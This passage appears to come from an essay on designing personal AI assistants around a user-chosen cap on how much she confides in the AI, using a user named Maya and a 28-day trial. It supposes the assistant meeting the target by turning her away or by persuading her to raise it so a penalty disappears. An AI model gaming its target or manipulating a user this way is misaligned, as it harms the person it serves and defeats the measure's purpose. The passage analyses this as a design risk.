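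A target can protect people only if they choose it well. As the table shows, the assistant can still meet Maya's 30% target by turning her away. It could also persuade her to raise the target to 40%, which would remove the penalty without changing anything else. She might also raise it without being persuaded. In the 28-day trial, people became more willing to confide in AI after a month of personal conversations, so a target she set in June might seem too strict to her by August.

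The developer could ask the user for her target share outside the chat, before she starts using the assistant, and make her wait a week before she can raise it. That prevents impulsive changes, but if her sister stops speaking to her, she has to spend that week with an assistant still trained to hold back.
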